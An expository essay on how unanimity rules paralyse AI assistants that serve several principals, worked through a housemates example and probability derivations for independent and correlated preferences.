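# Decision paralysis as the number of principals with distinct utilities grows

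## Principals, unanimous improvements and defaults

Decision paralysis is a problem in the design of artificial assistants that serve more than one person, such as a family's household assistant, software that answers to a firm's several owners, or a public agency's system that works for departments with different aims. The designer must decide what the assistant does when the people it serves disagree. One cautious rule is unanimity, under which the assistant changes something only if everyone it serves prefers the change. But each added person may object, so the number of changes that pass can shrink as the group grows, until none passes and the assistant leaves everything as it was, even where most of the group would gain a great deal from a change.

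A *principal*, a term borrowed from law, is a person or body on whose behalf an assistant acts. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, extend to software the duties of loyalty and care that a trustee or doctor owes a principal. They point out that a system's users may not be its principals. For example, a medical system's principals may be patients while someone else operates it. There are n principals and m *options*, the courses of action open to the assistant. One option is always the *default*, which is what happens if the assistant changes nothing.

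The remaining terms come from economics. A *utility function* records one principal's preferences as numbers, with higher numbers for options the principal likes better. These numbers have no common unit, since all of a principal's ratings can be doubled, or raised by ten, without changing any of that principal's choices. Two options are *comparable* when all principals rank them the same way. An option is *undominated* when there is no other option that every principal prefers to it. A *unanimous improvement* is a change from the default that every principal prefers.

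### Four housemates and a spare room

Suppose Nora, Omar, Pia and Quinn share a house and an assistant that manages it. The spare room is full of boxes. The assistant can leave it that way (the default, D), turn it into a study (A), turn it into a workshop (B) or find a lodger (C). The housemates rate the options out of ten.

| Option | Nora | Omar | Pia | Quinn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
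| D: leave the boxes | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| A: study | 9 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 28 |
| B: workshop | 6 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 25 |
| C: lodger | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 23 |

If the assistant serves Nora alone, all six pairs of options are comparable and A is best. When Omar moves in, A, B and C all still beat D, but Nora prefers A to B and Omar prefers B to A, so that pair is no longer comparable. B and C are no longer comparable either, which leaves four comparable pairs.

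Pia rates the study below the boxes. With three housemates, only B and C are unanimous improvements on D, and the three agree on no other comparisons. Quinn likes only the study. Once Quinn's ratings count, no option is a unanimous improvement on D, and no two options are comparable.

Yet D has the lowest total of the four. Nora would gain four points from the study, Omar two and Quinn three, while Pia would lose one. An assistant bound by unanimity is then in *paralysis*, meaning that it is not allowed to act even though an available change would bring most of its principals large gains.

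Whether a group deadlocks depends on its members' preferences as well as their number. Pia and Quinn could have produced the same deadlock without the other two, since Pia rejects A and Quinn rejects both B and C. Two people with opposed preferences can block an option that twenty like-minded people would accept. A larger group is therefore not always more prone to deadlock than a smaller one, but if the list of options is fixed, adding a principal to any group can remove a unanimous improvement and can never create one.

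### Why a designer might want unanimity

A designer can defend an assistant that keeps the boxes when three of four housemates want a study, even though it looks like a bad assistant.

Adding up ratings assumes that a point is worth the same to everyone, and nothing in the utility functions supports that. Multiplying Pia's ratings by ten preserves all her preferences, but the totals become 64 for A and 65 for D, which reverses their order. The result therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Unanimity depends only on whether each person's rating rises, so it doesn't require comparing one person's gain with another's.

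It also protects each principal from ending up worse off than under the default, so Pia can sign up to the shared assistant without having to trust the other three. This protection covers only losses relative to the default, so it doesn't help someone the default already treats badly.

Similar reasons appear in work on bargaining between AI systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk has a research agenda on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all parties better off whatever their original strategies were. Part of the appeal is that the parties don't have to agree on what is fair, and the balance of bargaining power doesn't change. The Center also warns that there is no guarantee the parties will adopt such changes.

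The law of trusts and companies requires less than unanimity. A fiduciary with several beneficiaries owes them a duty of impartiality. Benthall and Shekman explain that this duty permits unequal treatment, as long as neither self-interest nor favoritism influences how the fiduciary balances the beneficiaries' interests. Company directors may also weight classes of shareholders differently as circumstances change. So a designer who insists on unanimity chooses a stricter standard than the one that binds most human agents with several principals.

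### Two rules and three outcomes

When principals disagree, the designer needs a rule for what the assistant may do. Under the *inertia rule*, named after an assumption of the economist Truman Bewley, the assistant leaves the default only for a unanimous improvement. Under the *free-choice rule*, it may choose any undominated option, even if it is not a unanimous improvement on the default.

| Principals | Inertia rule: may leave D for | Free-choice rule: may choose |
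|---|---|---|
| Nora | A, B or C | A |
| Nora, Omar | A, B or C | A or B |
| Nora, Omar, Pia | B or C | A, B or C |
| All four | nothing | A, B, C or D |

With Nora alone, a sensible assistant under the inertia rule would still pick A. The rule only determines when the assistant may move. As people join, the inertia rule permits fewer moves and the free-choice rule permits more. With three housemates, the free-choice rule already lets the assistant build the study over Pia's objection.

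Three easily confused things can follow: inaction, an entrenched default and an arbitrary choice. Inaction describes the assistant's behavior at one moment, and it may be harmless, as when the assistant waits for Quinn to answer a question. An entrenched default is an option that survives round after round because it has the privileged position. Keeping it in place can take a lot of work. If the boxes sat in a rented unit, an assistant that paid the bill every month would be busy, but the default would still be entrenched. In an arbitrary choice, the assistant acts, but which undominated option it takes depends on a coin flip, the order of a list or the designer's own taste rather than on the principals' preferences.

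In the old story, Buridan's ass starves because it cannot tell which of two haystacks is better. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, uses the story to distinguish an *optimal* option, which is at least as good as every other, from a *maximal* one, to which no other is better. The ass held out for an optimal haystack when a maximal one would have been enough. The story is a poor illustration of unanimity, because both haystacks were better than starving and so even the inertia rule would have let the ass eat.

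A narrower form of the free-choice rule allows only options that rank first on at least one utility function. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) sets out this test alongside the undominated test. For the four housemates, the narrower test leaves A, the favorite of Nora and Quinn, and B, the favorite of Omar and Pia. It eliminates the boxes because they are nobody's favorite, whereas the inertia rule would keep them indefinitely. The paper also allows an assistant to hand the decision back to the human instead of implementing its proposal or doing nothing. This settles the matter when there is one human, but four who disagree would still have to resolve their disagreement.

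### Several values in one person

A single person can have the same conflicts as a group. Suppose Nora lives alone and cares about money, quiet, space and company, and will not exchange any of these for another at a fixed rate. If we relabel the four columns of the ratings table with those goods, the arithmetic is unchanged. The study improves three things she cares about and worsens one, so she cannot say that she prefers it to the boxes. Each such good is a *value dimension*, and k is the number of value dimensions each principal has. For unanimity, a principal with k value dimensions behaves like k principals. A group of n people therefore gives the assistant n times k columns, and an option must do better than the default in every one. How fast agreement disappears as the number of columns grows depends on how the ratings are related.

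When individuals' own preferences are incomplete, many or even all ways of dividing goods can be Pareto optimal, meaning undominated, as Mandler (2016) observes in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*. A principal who is undecided about a change blocks it just as an opponent would. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, consider groups in which some people prefer one policy to another and the rest reserve judgment. The usual unanimity principle does not apply there, so they propose a companion to it: if nobody thinks the second policy is at least as good as the first, a planner should not think so either. If three housemates want a study and the fourth cannot assess it, this companion principle stops the planner from ranking the default above the study but does not require the planner to rank the study higher.

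An assistant has to find out which principals are torn, but common training methods hide this conflict. Developers of language models often ask people to pick the better of two answers without letting them say the two are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose will look erratic, because they may give the opposite answer to the same question at another time. Letting people keep both options reveals the dimensions of value behind their choices. In a simulation with two hidden utility functions, a statistical model recovered both from 100 choices, up to changes of scale that leave the choices the same.

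A person with k values is only partly like a group of k people, because the person can think further and discover a trade-off between the values. Sen accordingly distinguishes "tentative" gaps in a ranking, which more information or reflection might close, from gaps that remain however far one reasons.

### From utility theory to AI

Standard utility theory assumes *completeness*, which means that of any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who built the theory, conceded in 1944 that one might doubt this, and mentioned a many-dimensional notion of utility without working it out. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed a parallel theory that drops the assumption. One of its theorems was false as first stated, and Aumann's 1964 correction showed that the theorem holds when a finite number of linear functions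 define the preference. Aumann's method looks for a single function that agrees with the preference on every pair of options the preference ranks. Such a function also ranks the remaining pairs, and nobody can recover the original preference from it. The housemates' totals of 28 and 20 have the same defect, because they don't show Pia's objection.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, kept the whole set of functions instead. Write p and q for two lotteries, that is, options with uncertain results, and U for a set of utility functions. Their representation is:

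p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the average value of u under p. The 2002 draft of the article contains the proof that such a set exists whenever a preference satisfies two conditions (and the possible prizes form a compact set, a technical restriction). Independence requires that mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves their ranking alone. Continuity requires that a ranking which holds all along a sequence of lotteries also holds in the limit. Completeness is not needed. The draft offers a torn individual and a decision maker composed of several agents as two readings of the same mathematics, which is why principals and value dimensions can share one set of columns.

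Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, brought partial orders into the debate on AI safety. He argued that a system making high-stakes decisions about human lives, such as one that allocates doctors' time, should not maximize a single objective function. He based this on proofs in population ethics that certain attractive principles jointly require a cycle, in which one outcome is at least as good as a second, the second at least as good as a third, and so on until the chain contradicts itself. No complete ranking can satisfy all the principles. A partially ordered objective avoids outright contradiction by treating some links of the cycle as incomparable. Eckersley proved that at least two links must be incomparable, because if only one were, the rest of the chain would still determine how that pair compares.

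He acknowledged that when the order doesn't determine a choice, the agent is torn and cannot act. It might do nothing, ask for human supervision, choose at random, search harder for a clearly preferable action, treat the options as equally good, or do research to break the tie, but he thought none of these ideal. He also considered a version with probabilities, in which the agent takes the option most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. He hoped the approach would make agents more restrained, and conjectured, without proof, that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would not disempower others unless those others threatened a wide range of objectives.

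Benthall and Shekman applied Eckersley's proposal for conflicts between ethical principles to conflicts between principals, and they allow the combined objective of a fiduciary system to be partially ordered. The essay *Why Not Subagents?* works in the opposite direction, restating an argument that any system with incomplete preferences can be treated as a committee of utility maximizers if nobody can exploit the system.

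### Five views of the problem

The severity of paralysis depends first on how much the principals' preferences overlap. On one view, each added principal is another chance of a veto, so with enough principals a veto is nearly certain. Others reply that people who share a house, a firm or a country also share interests, so unanimous improvements disappear more slowly as principals are added. If Quinn had shared Pia's tastes, neither the workshop nor the lodger would have been vetoed.

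Another view is that the list of options need not be fixed. A proposal has d *adjustable features* that the assistant can vary separately, such as who pays and who gets which hours in the study. Pia loses one point from the study and the others gain nine between them. If a cut in her rent were worth more than a point to her and cost the others less than they gain, all four would prefer the package. Whether anyone can build such a package is a practical question with different answers for a household and a ministry.

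Some hold that incomparability need not mean inaction, and they point to the default. If the landlord were about to take the room back, and all four rated losing it at 2, every option in the table, including the boxes, would be a unanimous improvement. The inertia rule can be no more reasonable than the default it protects. The remaining view is that unanimity is too strict a requirement, and that the four would be better served by a *supermajority rule*, which permits a change when a fixed share of principals, more than half but less than all, prefers it. A threshold of three-quarters would be low enough for the study to pass.

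All five views also depend on whether principals report truthfully. Benthall and Shekman cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which any method of choosing one winner from ranked ballots either has a dictator, allows only two possible outcomes or rewards insincere ballots in some cases. Unanimity tempts each principal to become a *holdout*, someone who refuses a beneficial change to get better terms. In the house before Quinn arrived, Nora and Omar each thought the workshop and the lodger were both better than the boxes. Nora would rather have the lodger, so she says that the workshop is worse than the boxes. Omar would rather have the workshop, so he says the same about the lodger. Together, these false reports leave the assistant with nothing it may do.

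## How fast agreement vanishes when preferences are independent

A counting argument predicts paralysis even when every principal is reasonable and honest. Suppose n principals each rank the same fixed list of m options, with no ties. Each principal is equally likely to have any ranking, and one principal's ranking carries no information about another's. Everyone reports truthfully, so false refusals like Nora's and Omar's don't occur.

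In *The Number of Outcomes in the Pareto-Optimal Set of Discrete Bargaining Games*, O'Neill (1981) asked how many of m outcomes will be undominated when n players must settle on one and all rankings are equally likely. Nobody thinks real preferences are this unrelated, but the model gives exact answers, and these are the best support for the view that agreement collapses for purely mathematical reasons.

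### Whether two options are comparable

Take any two options, such as the study and the workshop. Nora prefers one of them. Omar prefers the same one with chance 1/2, and so does each further principal, whatever the others think. All n therefore rank the pair the same way with chance

(1/2)^(n−1) = 2^(1−n).

The chance that two options are comparable is 1/2 for two principals, 1/8 for four and 1/512 for ten, regardless of how many other options are on the list. Four options make six pairs, so four independent principals would agree on an average of 0.75 pairs. It is therefore not unusual that the housemates agreed on none.

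The chance of agreement falls faster when principals have several value dimensions, because a principal with k of them counts as k principals. If the rankings on those dimensions are also independent, the chance for n principals is 2^(1−nk). For four people with three value dimensions each, that is one in 2,048, the same as for twelve people with one dimension each. Giving every principal one more dimension has the same effect as adding n principals with one dimension each.

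The inertia rule requires every principal to prefer the alternative to the default, which is stricter than requiring the two to be comparable. A particular alternative meets this requirement with probability 2^(−n), half the probability that the pair is comparable.

### Counting the undominated options

An assistant choosing among m options for n principals has m−1 alternatives to the default. On average, (m−1)/2^n of them are unanimous improvements. With ten options and five principals, that is 9/32, or 0.28. The chance that at least one exists is lower than 0.28, because a default that everyone happens to dislike may have several improvements, which raises the average, while most other defaults have none.

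The exact chance comes from counting undominated options. E(m,n) is the average number of them when n principals rank m options. With one principal there is a single favorite, so E(m,1) = 1. With more principals, we can list the options in the last principal's order, best first, and consider the option in place i. No option below it can dominate it, because the last principal likes those options less. The last principal prefers all i−1 options above it, so it is undominated unless the other n−1 principals all prefer the same one of those options to it.

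That is the original problem with one principal fewer and only i options. The other principals' rankings are independent of the order in the line, so the option in place i is no more or less likely to survive than the ones above it. Its chance is E(i,n−1)/i. Adding up these chances over all the places gives

E(m,n) = E(1,n−1)/1 + E(2,n−1)/2 + … + E(m,n−1)/m.

For two principals, every numerator is 1, so the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 2.93 for ten options. Putting the two-principal results back into the formula gives the results for three principals, and so on.

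If the default is chosen uniformly at random from the m options, it is undominated with probability E(m,n)/m, and some single alternative is better for every principal with probability 1 − E(m,n)/m.

| Principals | Undominated, of 10 | Chance of a unanimous improvement | Undominated, of 1,000 | Chance of a unanimous improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 2.93 | 0.71 | 7.5 | 0.99 |
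| 3 | 5.06 | 0.49 | 29 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 6.86 | 0.31 | 76 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 8.13 | 0.19 | 157 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 9.69 | 0.03 | 537 | 0.46 |

With ten options, an assistant following the inertia rule can usually act for two principals but seldom for five. With five principals, the free-choice rule permits about eight of the ten options, so the assistant needs some other basis for choosing among them.

These are averages. For two principals and ten options, the number of undominated options has a standard deviation of about 1.2, so a particular pair may well find two or four. But the number never falls when someone joins, because a newcomer cannot create a unanimous preference. Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues prove this for any strict rankings, independent or not, in *Can we reach Pareto optimal outcomes using bottom-up approaches?* (2016).

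### Long lists

O'Neill's formula for the average is a single sum with alternating signs, and it gives the same values as the recursion. Mathematicians already had the result. Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel (1966), in *On the distribution of the number of admissible points*, had derived it while trying to describe the boundary of a cloud of random points. If each option is a point and each principal's rating is one of its coordinates, the undominated options are the points on the upper boundary of the cloud. For a fixed number of principals and a very long list, the average number is about

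(ln m)^(n−1) / (n−1)!

where ln is the natural logarithm and (n−1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n−1. Bai, Chao and colleagues (1998), in *On the variance of the number of maxima in random vectors*, list a string of later papers on the same average, some of which simplified the proofs of others. Bentley, Kung, Schkolnick and Thompson treated it in a computing journal in 1978, in *On the average number of maxima in a set of vectors and applications*, and O'Neill's bargaining paper is on the list too.

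The formula is inaccurate for short lists. With five principals and ten options, it gives 1.2, when the true average is 8.13. Even with 1,000 options, it gives 95 instead of 157. Bai and colleagues put the relative error at around 1/ln m, which shrinks very slowly as the number of options m grows.

In the formula, m grows much faster than any fixed power of ln m. If the group stays the same size while the list gets longer, the undominated options become a vanishing share of the list, and a randomly placed default almost always has a unanimous improvement. Any conclusion drawn from the formula therefore depends on how fast the list grows compared with the group.

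Engineers face the same effect when they design for many objectives at once. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) examines how adding objectives changes such problems and the algorithms used to solve them, partly through experiments on NK landscapes, which are artificial test problems whose parts interact. On NK landscapes, fewer than 5% of solutions are undominated with two objectives, about half with seven and more than 99% with twenty, according to *Balancing Pareto Front exploration of Non-dominated Tournament Genetic Algorithm (B-NTGA)* (2024). The paper concludes that engineers then need some criterion other than dominance to narrow down the solutions.

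### Two thresholds

The number of principals needed to cancel the advantage of a long list of options depends on whether we consider a typical option or the whole list.

A typical option can be described by its percentile in each principal's ranking. If its percentile in Omar's ranking is 0.7, he likes 70% of options less, and a random rival has a 0.3 chance of beating it in his ranking. Because preferences are independent, the chance that the rival beats it in all n principals' rankings is the product of n such chances. Percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the natural logarithm of each of these chances averages −1. The n logarithms therefore add up to about −n for a typical option, which makes the product about e^(−n), where e is about 2.718. With m options on the list, about m·e^(−n) of them dominate the typical option. That number drops below one when n exceeds ln m.

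Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, prove that with n principals and m options, the chance that a given option is undominated tends to zero if n grows more slowly than ln m and to one if n grows faster. They also discuss an earlier approximation by Hwang, in which the chance is about one half when n equals ln m and most of the rise happens within a few multiples of the square root of ln m on either side. For 1,000 options, ln m is 6.9, and the recursion gives a chance of 40% with seven principals and 54% with eight.

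The threshold for the whole list is higher, because a few options remain dominated after the typical one no longer is. There are m(m−1), or roughly m², ordered pairs of an option and a rival, and in each pair the rival dominates the option with probability 2^(−n). The average number of cases of dominance is therefore about m²/2^n, which falls below one when n exceeds 2 log₂ m, where log₂ m is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to m. With 1,000 options and 20 principals, there are 999,000 ordered pairs and, on average, 0.95 cases of dominance.

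| Options | Typical option undominated beyond (ln m) | Virtually no option dominated beyond (2 log₂ m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 principals | 6.6 principals |
| 100 | 4.6 | 13.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 39.9 |

Squaring the number of options, from a thousand to a million, only doubles both thresholds. Having the assistant consider more options therefore does little to preserve unanimity if those options are random. Each principal's value dimensions also count separately, so five principals with four dimensions each have 20 columns between them, enough to leave almost no option dominated on a list of 1,000.

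The two thresholds differ because e^(−n) is smaller than 2^(−n). The average chance that a rival dominates an option is 2^(−n), but much of that average comes from a minority of options that nearly every principal rates poorly. An assistant whose default is one of those options can still act when an assistant with an ordinary default cannot.

*Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) describes what happens around the higher threshold. It uses n for the number of options and d for the number of principals, and low ratings are better than high ones, but the mathematics is otherwise the same. If there are 2 log₂ m + c principals and the list is long, the number of dominated options follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of rare events, with mean 2^(−c). When c is zero, one option is dominated on average, and there is a 37% chance that none is. Adding three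 principals cuts the average to 1/8 and raises the chance of none to 88%. Removing three instead would leave about eight dominated options, which is still very few on a list of a thousand.

Ilienko and Jin also show that near this threshold each dominated option has just one rival that dominates it. If the default is one of these options, the inertia rule leaves the assistant exactly one permitted move. Options with two or more dominating rivals disappear earlier, at around e·ln m − ½ ln ln m principals, or about 18 for a list of 1,000 options.

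An assistant cannot make up for this by moving in small steps, each a unanimous improvement on the last. If everyone prefers B to A and C to B, everyone also prefers C to A, so C was available from the start. Long sequences of this kind are also rarer than single improvements. Bollobás and Brightwell (1995), in *Random high-dimensional orders*, found the number of principals at which a sequence of t options, each unanimously better than the one before, ceases to exist. It is t/ln(t!) times ln m. For t = 2 this is 2 log₂ m, so mathematicians knew where the higher threshold was three decades before Ilienko and Jin described the count there. For t = 3 it is only 1.67 times ln m, or about 12 principals for a list of 1,000 options.

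Below the thresholds, the sequences are still short. With two principals, the longest contains about 2√m of the m options, or 2,000 out of a million. For larger groups of n principals, its length grows in proportion to m^(1/n), and Pittel (2026) proves in *On increasing sequences formed by points from a random finite subset* that the multiplier is less than e. With ten principals and a million options, the longest sequence would contain fewer than eleven options if the large-m result holds at that size.

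### A default in the middle of everyone's ranking

A randomly placed default can be almost anything, including somebody's favorite. Many actual defaults are more like the boxes in the spare room, tolerable to everyone and loved by no one. Suppose the default sits at everyone's median, so that any given alternative has an even chance of ranking above it with each principal. One alternative then fails to win over all n principals with chance 1 − 2^(−n). With 100 alternatives, the chance that at least one succeeds is

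1 − (1 − 2^(−n))^100.

That is 0.96 for five principals, 0.54 for seven and 0.09 for ten. For twenty it is about one in 10,000.

If the default is chosen at random from the same number of options, the chance that at least one option is better for everyone is 0.56 with five principals and 0.06 with ten. Random and median defaults have the same average number of unanimous improvements, 100/32 with five principals. But with a random default, these improvements are concentrated in the cases where the default is bad, while with a median default they are spread evenly across cases. A median default is therefore more likely to have at least one, though with ten principals the advantage is small.

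The quality of the default matters much more. If each principal prefers a share s of the alternatives to the default, any given alternative is a unanimous improvement with chance s^n. With 100 alternatives and a median default, where s is one half, the average number of unanimous improvements falls below one once there are seven principals. It takes 44 principals if the default is bad enough that s is 90%, and only four if it is good enough that s is 25%. Quite large groups can therefore still agree on a change when the default is bad, which is also when they have more reason to want one.

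With twenty principals, a median default and 100 alternatives, there is an 88% chance that at least one alternative has the support of fifteen or more principals. If ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and everyone gives the default a 5, the supporters of such an alternative gain an average of 2.5 points each. Yet the inertia rule blocks the change in all but about one case in 10,000, because it requires every principal to agree.

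The argument is somewhat weaker for very large groups. With 1,000 independent principals and the same 100 alternatives, the most popular alternative typically has the support of only about 54%. Unanimity is practically impossible, and so is finding an alternative that most people strongly want, because so many independent preferences nearly cancel. Inaction therefore does little harm per person. Independence makes paralysis likely in a town, as it does in a committee or an extended family, but the harm to each person is much greater in the smaller groups.

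### What the arithmetic assumes

The one-half probabilities can be multiplied only if the principals' rankings are independent. When principals share tastes, one person's approval makes the next person's more likely, so the chance of unanimity falls more slowly than 2^(−n). When their tastes are opposed, it falls faster, and if two people have exactly reversed rankings, they disagree about every pair of options. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues compared O'Neill's formula with real people's preferences over things like sushi, films and university courses, and found that the share of undominated options usually grew more slowly than the formula predicts. People who believe that shared interests can preserve unanimity are therefore disputing the independence assumption, which is the first step of the derivation.

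The assumption of a fixed list matters just as much. Adding random alternatives barely helps, because with a median default each new principal doubles the number needed. With forty principals, the assistant would need about a trillion alternatives before it could expect to find one unanimous improvement. But a good mediator designs options to meet objections, such as the study with a rent cut for Pia, and the model doesn't include options of this kind. Critics who rely on better proposals to produce agreement have this gap in mind.

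The model also leaves out how strongly people feel. It uses only rankings, so Pia's loss of one point blocks the study just as a loss of four would. That is an advantage for anyone who doubts that ratings can be compared between people. But it means the number of vetoes doesn't show how much compensation it would take to get one withdrawn, or how much harm the group would do by overriding one.

The effect of ties depends on whether indifference counts as consent or refusal. Suppose principals give each option a thumbs up or a thumbs down with equal chance. A principal then prefers a given alternative to the default a quarter of the time and is indifferent half the time. Ten principals would all accept the change about once in a million cases if indifference counts as refusal, and about once in eighteen if it counts as consent. With strict rankings, the figure was one in 1,024. Jacobovic and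 Zuk show that coarse ratings like these can change the threshold for a typical option only by a constant factor. If a rival needs only to match the option with every principal, thumbs up or down ratings raise the threshold from ln m to about 2.9 ln m, where m is the number of options. On a list of 1,000, that is a rise from seven principals to twenty. Counting indifference as consent therefore lets a designer serve a larger group, but the limit still grows only with the logarithm of the number of options.

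Unanimity is even harder to reach if principals don't always report their preferences truthfully. The formulas count all real improvements, including any that a holdout conceals. An assistant that relies on its principals' reports should therefore expect to find fewer permitted moves than the tables give.

Supporters of two of the rival views can accept every number above. The numbers show how rarely everyone prefers a change to the default, but they imply inaction only when combined with the inertia rule. People who think incomparability need not mean inaction reject that rule. Supporters of a supermajority rule object to requiring agreement from all n principals, which is the reason for the exponent n. In the example with twenty principals, a three-quarters threshold would allow the change that fifteen of them want.

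## How far shared preferences slow the loss of agreement

People who live or work together usually have related preferences. Nora, Omar, Pia and Quinn all want a working boiler and no leaks. How much each person likes a proposal depends partly on how good it is for the house and partly on private reasons. The larger the shared part, the more slowly unanimity disappears as the group grows.

### One shared part and many private parts

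Take one alternative to the default, and let X_i be the utility principal i would gain from it, so that X_i is negative if principal i prefers the default. Suppose these differences follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve for several quantities at once) with mean zero and the same variance for everyone, and that any two of them have correlation r. When r is zero the principals are independent, and when r is one they always agree. If r is not negative, and we measure each difference in units of its standard deviation, then

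X_i = √r · C + √(1−r) · E_i,

where C is the part everyone shares, E_i is principal i's private part, and all of these are independent standard normal variables.

With r = 1/2 the two parts have equal weight, and principal i prefers the alternative when E_i is greater than −C. All n principals therefore prefer it exactly when −C is the smallest of the n+1 numbers −C, E_1, …, E_n. Because the bell curve is symmetric, −C has the same distribution as each E_i, so each of the n+1 numbers is equally likely to be the smallest. Unanimous approval and unanimous rejection each have probability 1/(n+1), so two options are comparable with probability 2/(n+1). For ten principals that is 18%, compared with 0.2% if their preferences were independent.

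The effect on the search for a better option is even larger. With forty principals and a median default, a correlation of 1/2 cuts the number of random alternatives needed for one expected unanimous improvement from about a trillion to 41.

For other correlations there is no formula as simple as this one, but the rate of decline is easy to estimate. Among n people, the largest private objection is usually about √(2 ln n) standard deviations. The shared benefit has to outweigh it, so C must exceed √((1−r)/r) · √(2 ln n). A standard normal variable exceeds a large number t with chance of roughly e^(−t²/2), and substituting the threshold for t gives

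n^(−(1−r)/r).

Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, prove that this is the right order for any r between zero and one, apart from factors that grow like powers of ln n. The chance of unanimity falls as a power of n, rather than exponentially as it does under independence. Doubling a large group halves that chance when r = 1/2, but the group must grow about sixteenfold to halve it when r = 0.8.

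The exact chance is the average of Φ(C·√(r/(1−r)))^n over all values of C, where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Doubling it gives the chance that two options are comparable:

| Principals | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 67% | 80% |
| 5 | 6% | 15% | 33% | 58% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 3.7% | 18% | 46% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 0.6% | 10% | 37% |
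| 100 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 2% | 22% |

A designer can estimate r by counting how often two principals prefer the same option of a pair and comparing that rate with the first row. If they agree two-thirds of the time, r is about 1/2. Even a correlation of 0.2, which barely changes how often two people agree, makes agreement among ten about nineteen times as likely as it would be with no correlation.

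### Near-unanimity

When r = 1/2, every level of support from zero to n has the same chance, 1/(n+1). This is because the number of principals who prefer the alternative equals the number of private parts above −C, and −C is equally likely to hold any rank among them. With ten principals, a majority means six to ten supporters, so all ten prefer only one in five of the alternatives that a majority prefers. The inertia rule blocks the other four in five.

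Correlated preferences make inaction more harmful in very large groups, where it would be nearly harmless if preferences were independent. With 1,000 principals, a correlation of 1/2, a median default and 100 alternatives, about ten alternatives would have the support of at least 900 people, but the chance that any has unanimous support is under 10%. Shared preferences make unanimity more likely, but they also create popular proposals that a few objectors can block.

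The slow decline also depends on private objections following a bell curve, which makes extreme ones rare. But some objections are absolute, such as an allergy, a religious prohibition or a contract that forbids the change, and no shared benefit outweighs them. Suppose each principal independently has a 1% chance of such an objection to any given proposal. The chance that nobody has one is 0.99^n, which is 90% for ten principals, 37% for a hundred and less than 1% for five hundred. Absolute objections therefore hardly matter in a household or a small firm, but in a town they bring back the exponential decline, however much the residents otherwise have in common.

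### Unequal correlations

In most groups, some pairs of principals have more similar preferences than others. *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026) states Slepian's inequality, by which raising the correlations between normal variables while keeping their variances fixed raises the chance that all of them exceed given thresholds. If every pair of principals has a correlation of at least r, unanimity is therefore at least as likely as the column for r above shows.

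The average correlation gives no such guarantee. If ten principals form two blocs of five, with identical preferences within each bloc and unrelated preferences between them, the average correlation over all 45 pairs of principals is 0.44. The group then behaves like two independent people, who agree on half of all pairs of options. If nine principals instead have identical preferences and the tenth has exactly the opposite ones, the average correlation rises to 0.6, but the ten never all agree on any pair of options.

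The housemates' ratings have the same feature. The average correlation across the six pairs of people is almost exactly zero, but the correlation between Pia and Quinn is −0.84, and their vetoes alone are enough to rule out every option. A designer who wants to predict paralysis should look for the most opposed pair before computing an average.

Correlation also matters less when the group stays small and the list of options gets very long. In *The Pareto Secretary Problem*, Cristi, Kong and Zhang (2026) study how to pick an undominated candidate from a sequence when a rejected candidate cannot be recalled. Each candidate has several scores, which can stand for several principals' ratings. If the scores are normally distributed and none is completely determined by the others, the average number of undominated candidates in a long list grows as (ln m)^(n−1), where m is the number of candidates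 and n the number of scores. Correlation changes only the multiplier. This result is compatible with the other one because it holds the group fixed while the list grows, whereas the other adds people to a single comparison. The other result is more relevant to what happens as principals join.

Cristi and colleagues describe two extreme and opposite exceptions. In one, there are three scores and the third is the exact negative of the second, so every option is undominated, whatever its first score. In the other, which lies outside the bell-curve family, options come in tiers, and every option in a higher tier beats every option in a lower one on every score. When the list is long, the top tier almost always contains a single option, which everyone prefers.

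### Dividing a fixed total

On some questions, principals' interests necessarily conflict. If four housemates divide a fixed rent and each cares only about their own bill, any change that lowers one bill raises another. Every division is therefore undominated, so under the inertia rule the current division stays in place.

Preferences can also be only partly opposed. *Threshold phenomena in k-dominant skylines of random samples* (Hwang, Tsai and Chen, 2018) compares independent ratings with a model in which options are random points in a simplex. Each point is like a way to divide a pie into n shares, possibly with some left over. Everyone can gain from a different division only if their combined gains are no larger than the leftover part.

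If the default wastes a fraction s of the pie, the divisions that are better for everyone form a scaled-down copy of the whole set, with sides s times as long. A random alternative falls in that copy with chance s^n. Averaging over random defaults gives

n!·n!/(2n)!,

which is one in 184,756 for ten principals. Independence gives one in 1,024, and a correlation of 1/2 gives one in eleven. Yet the correlation between any two shares in this model is only −1/n, or −0.1 for ten people. Slight rivalry between every pair is enough to make unanimity far rarer than independence does.

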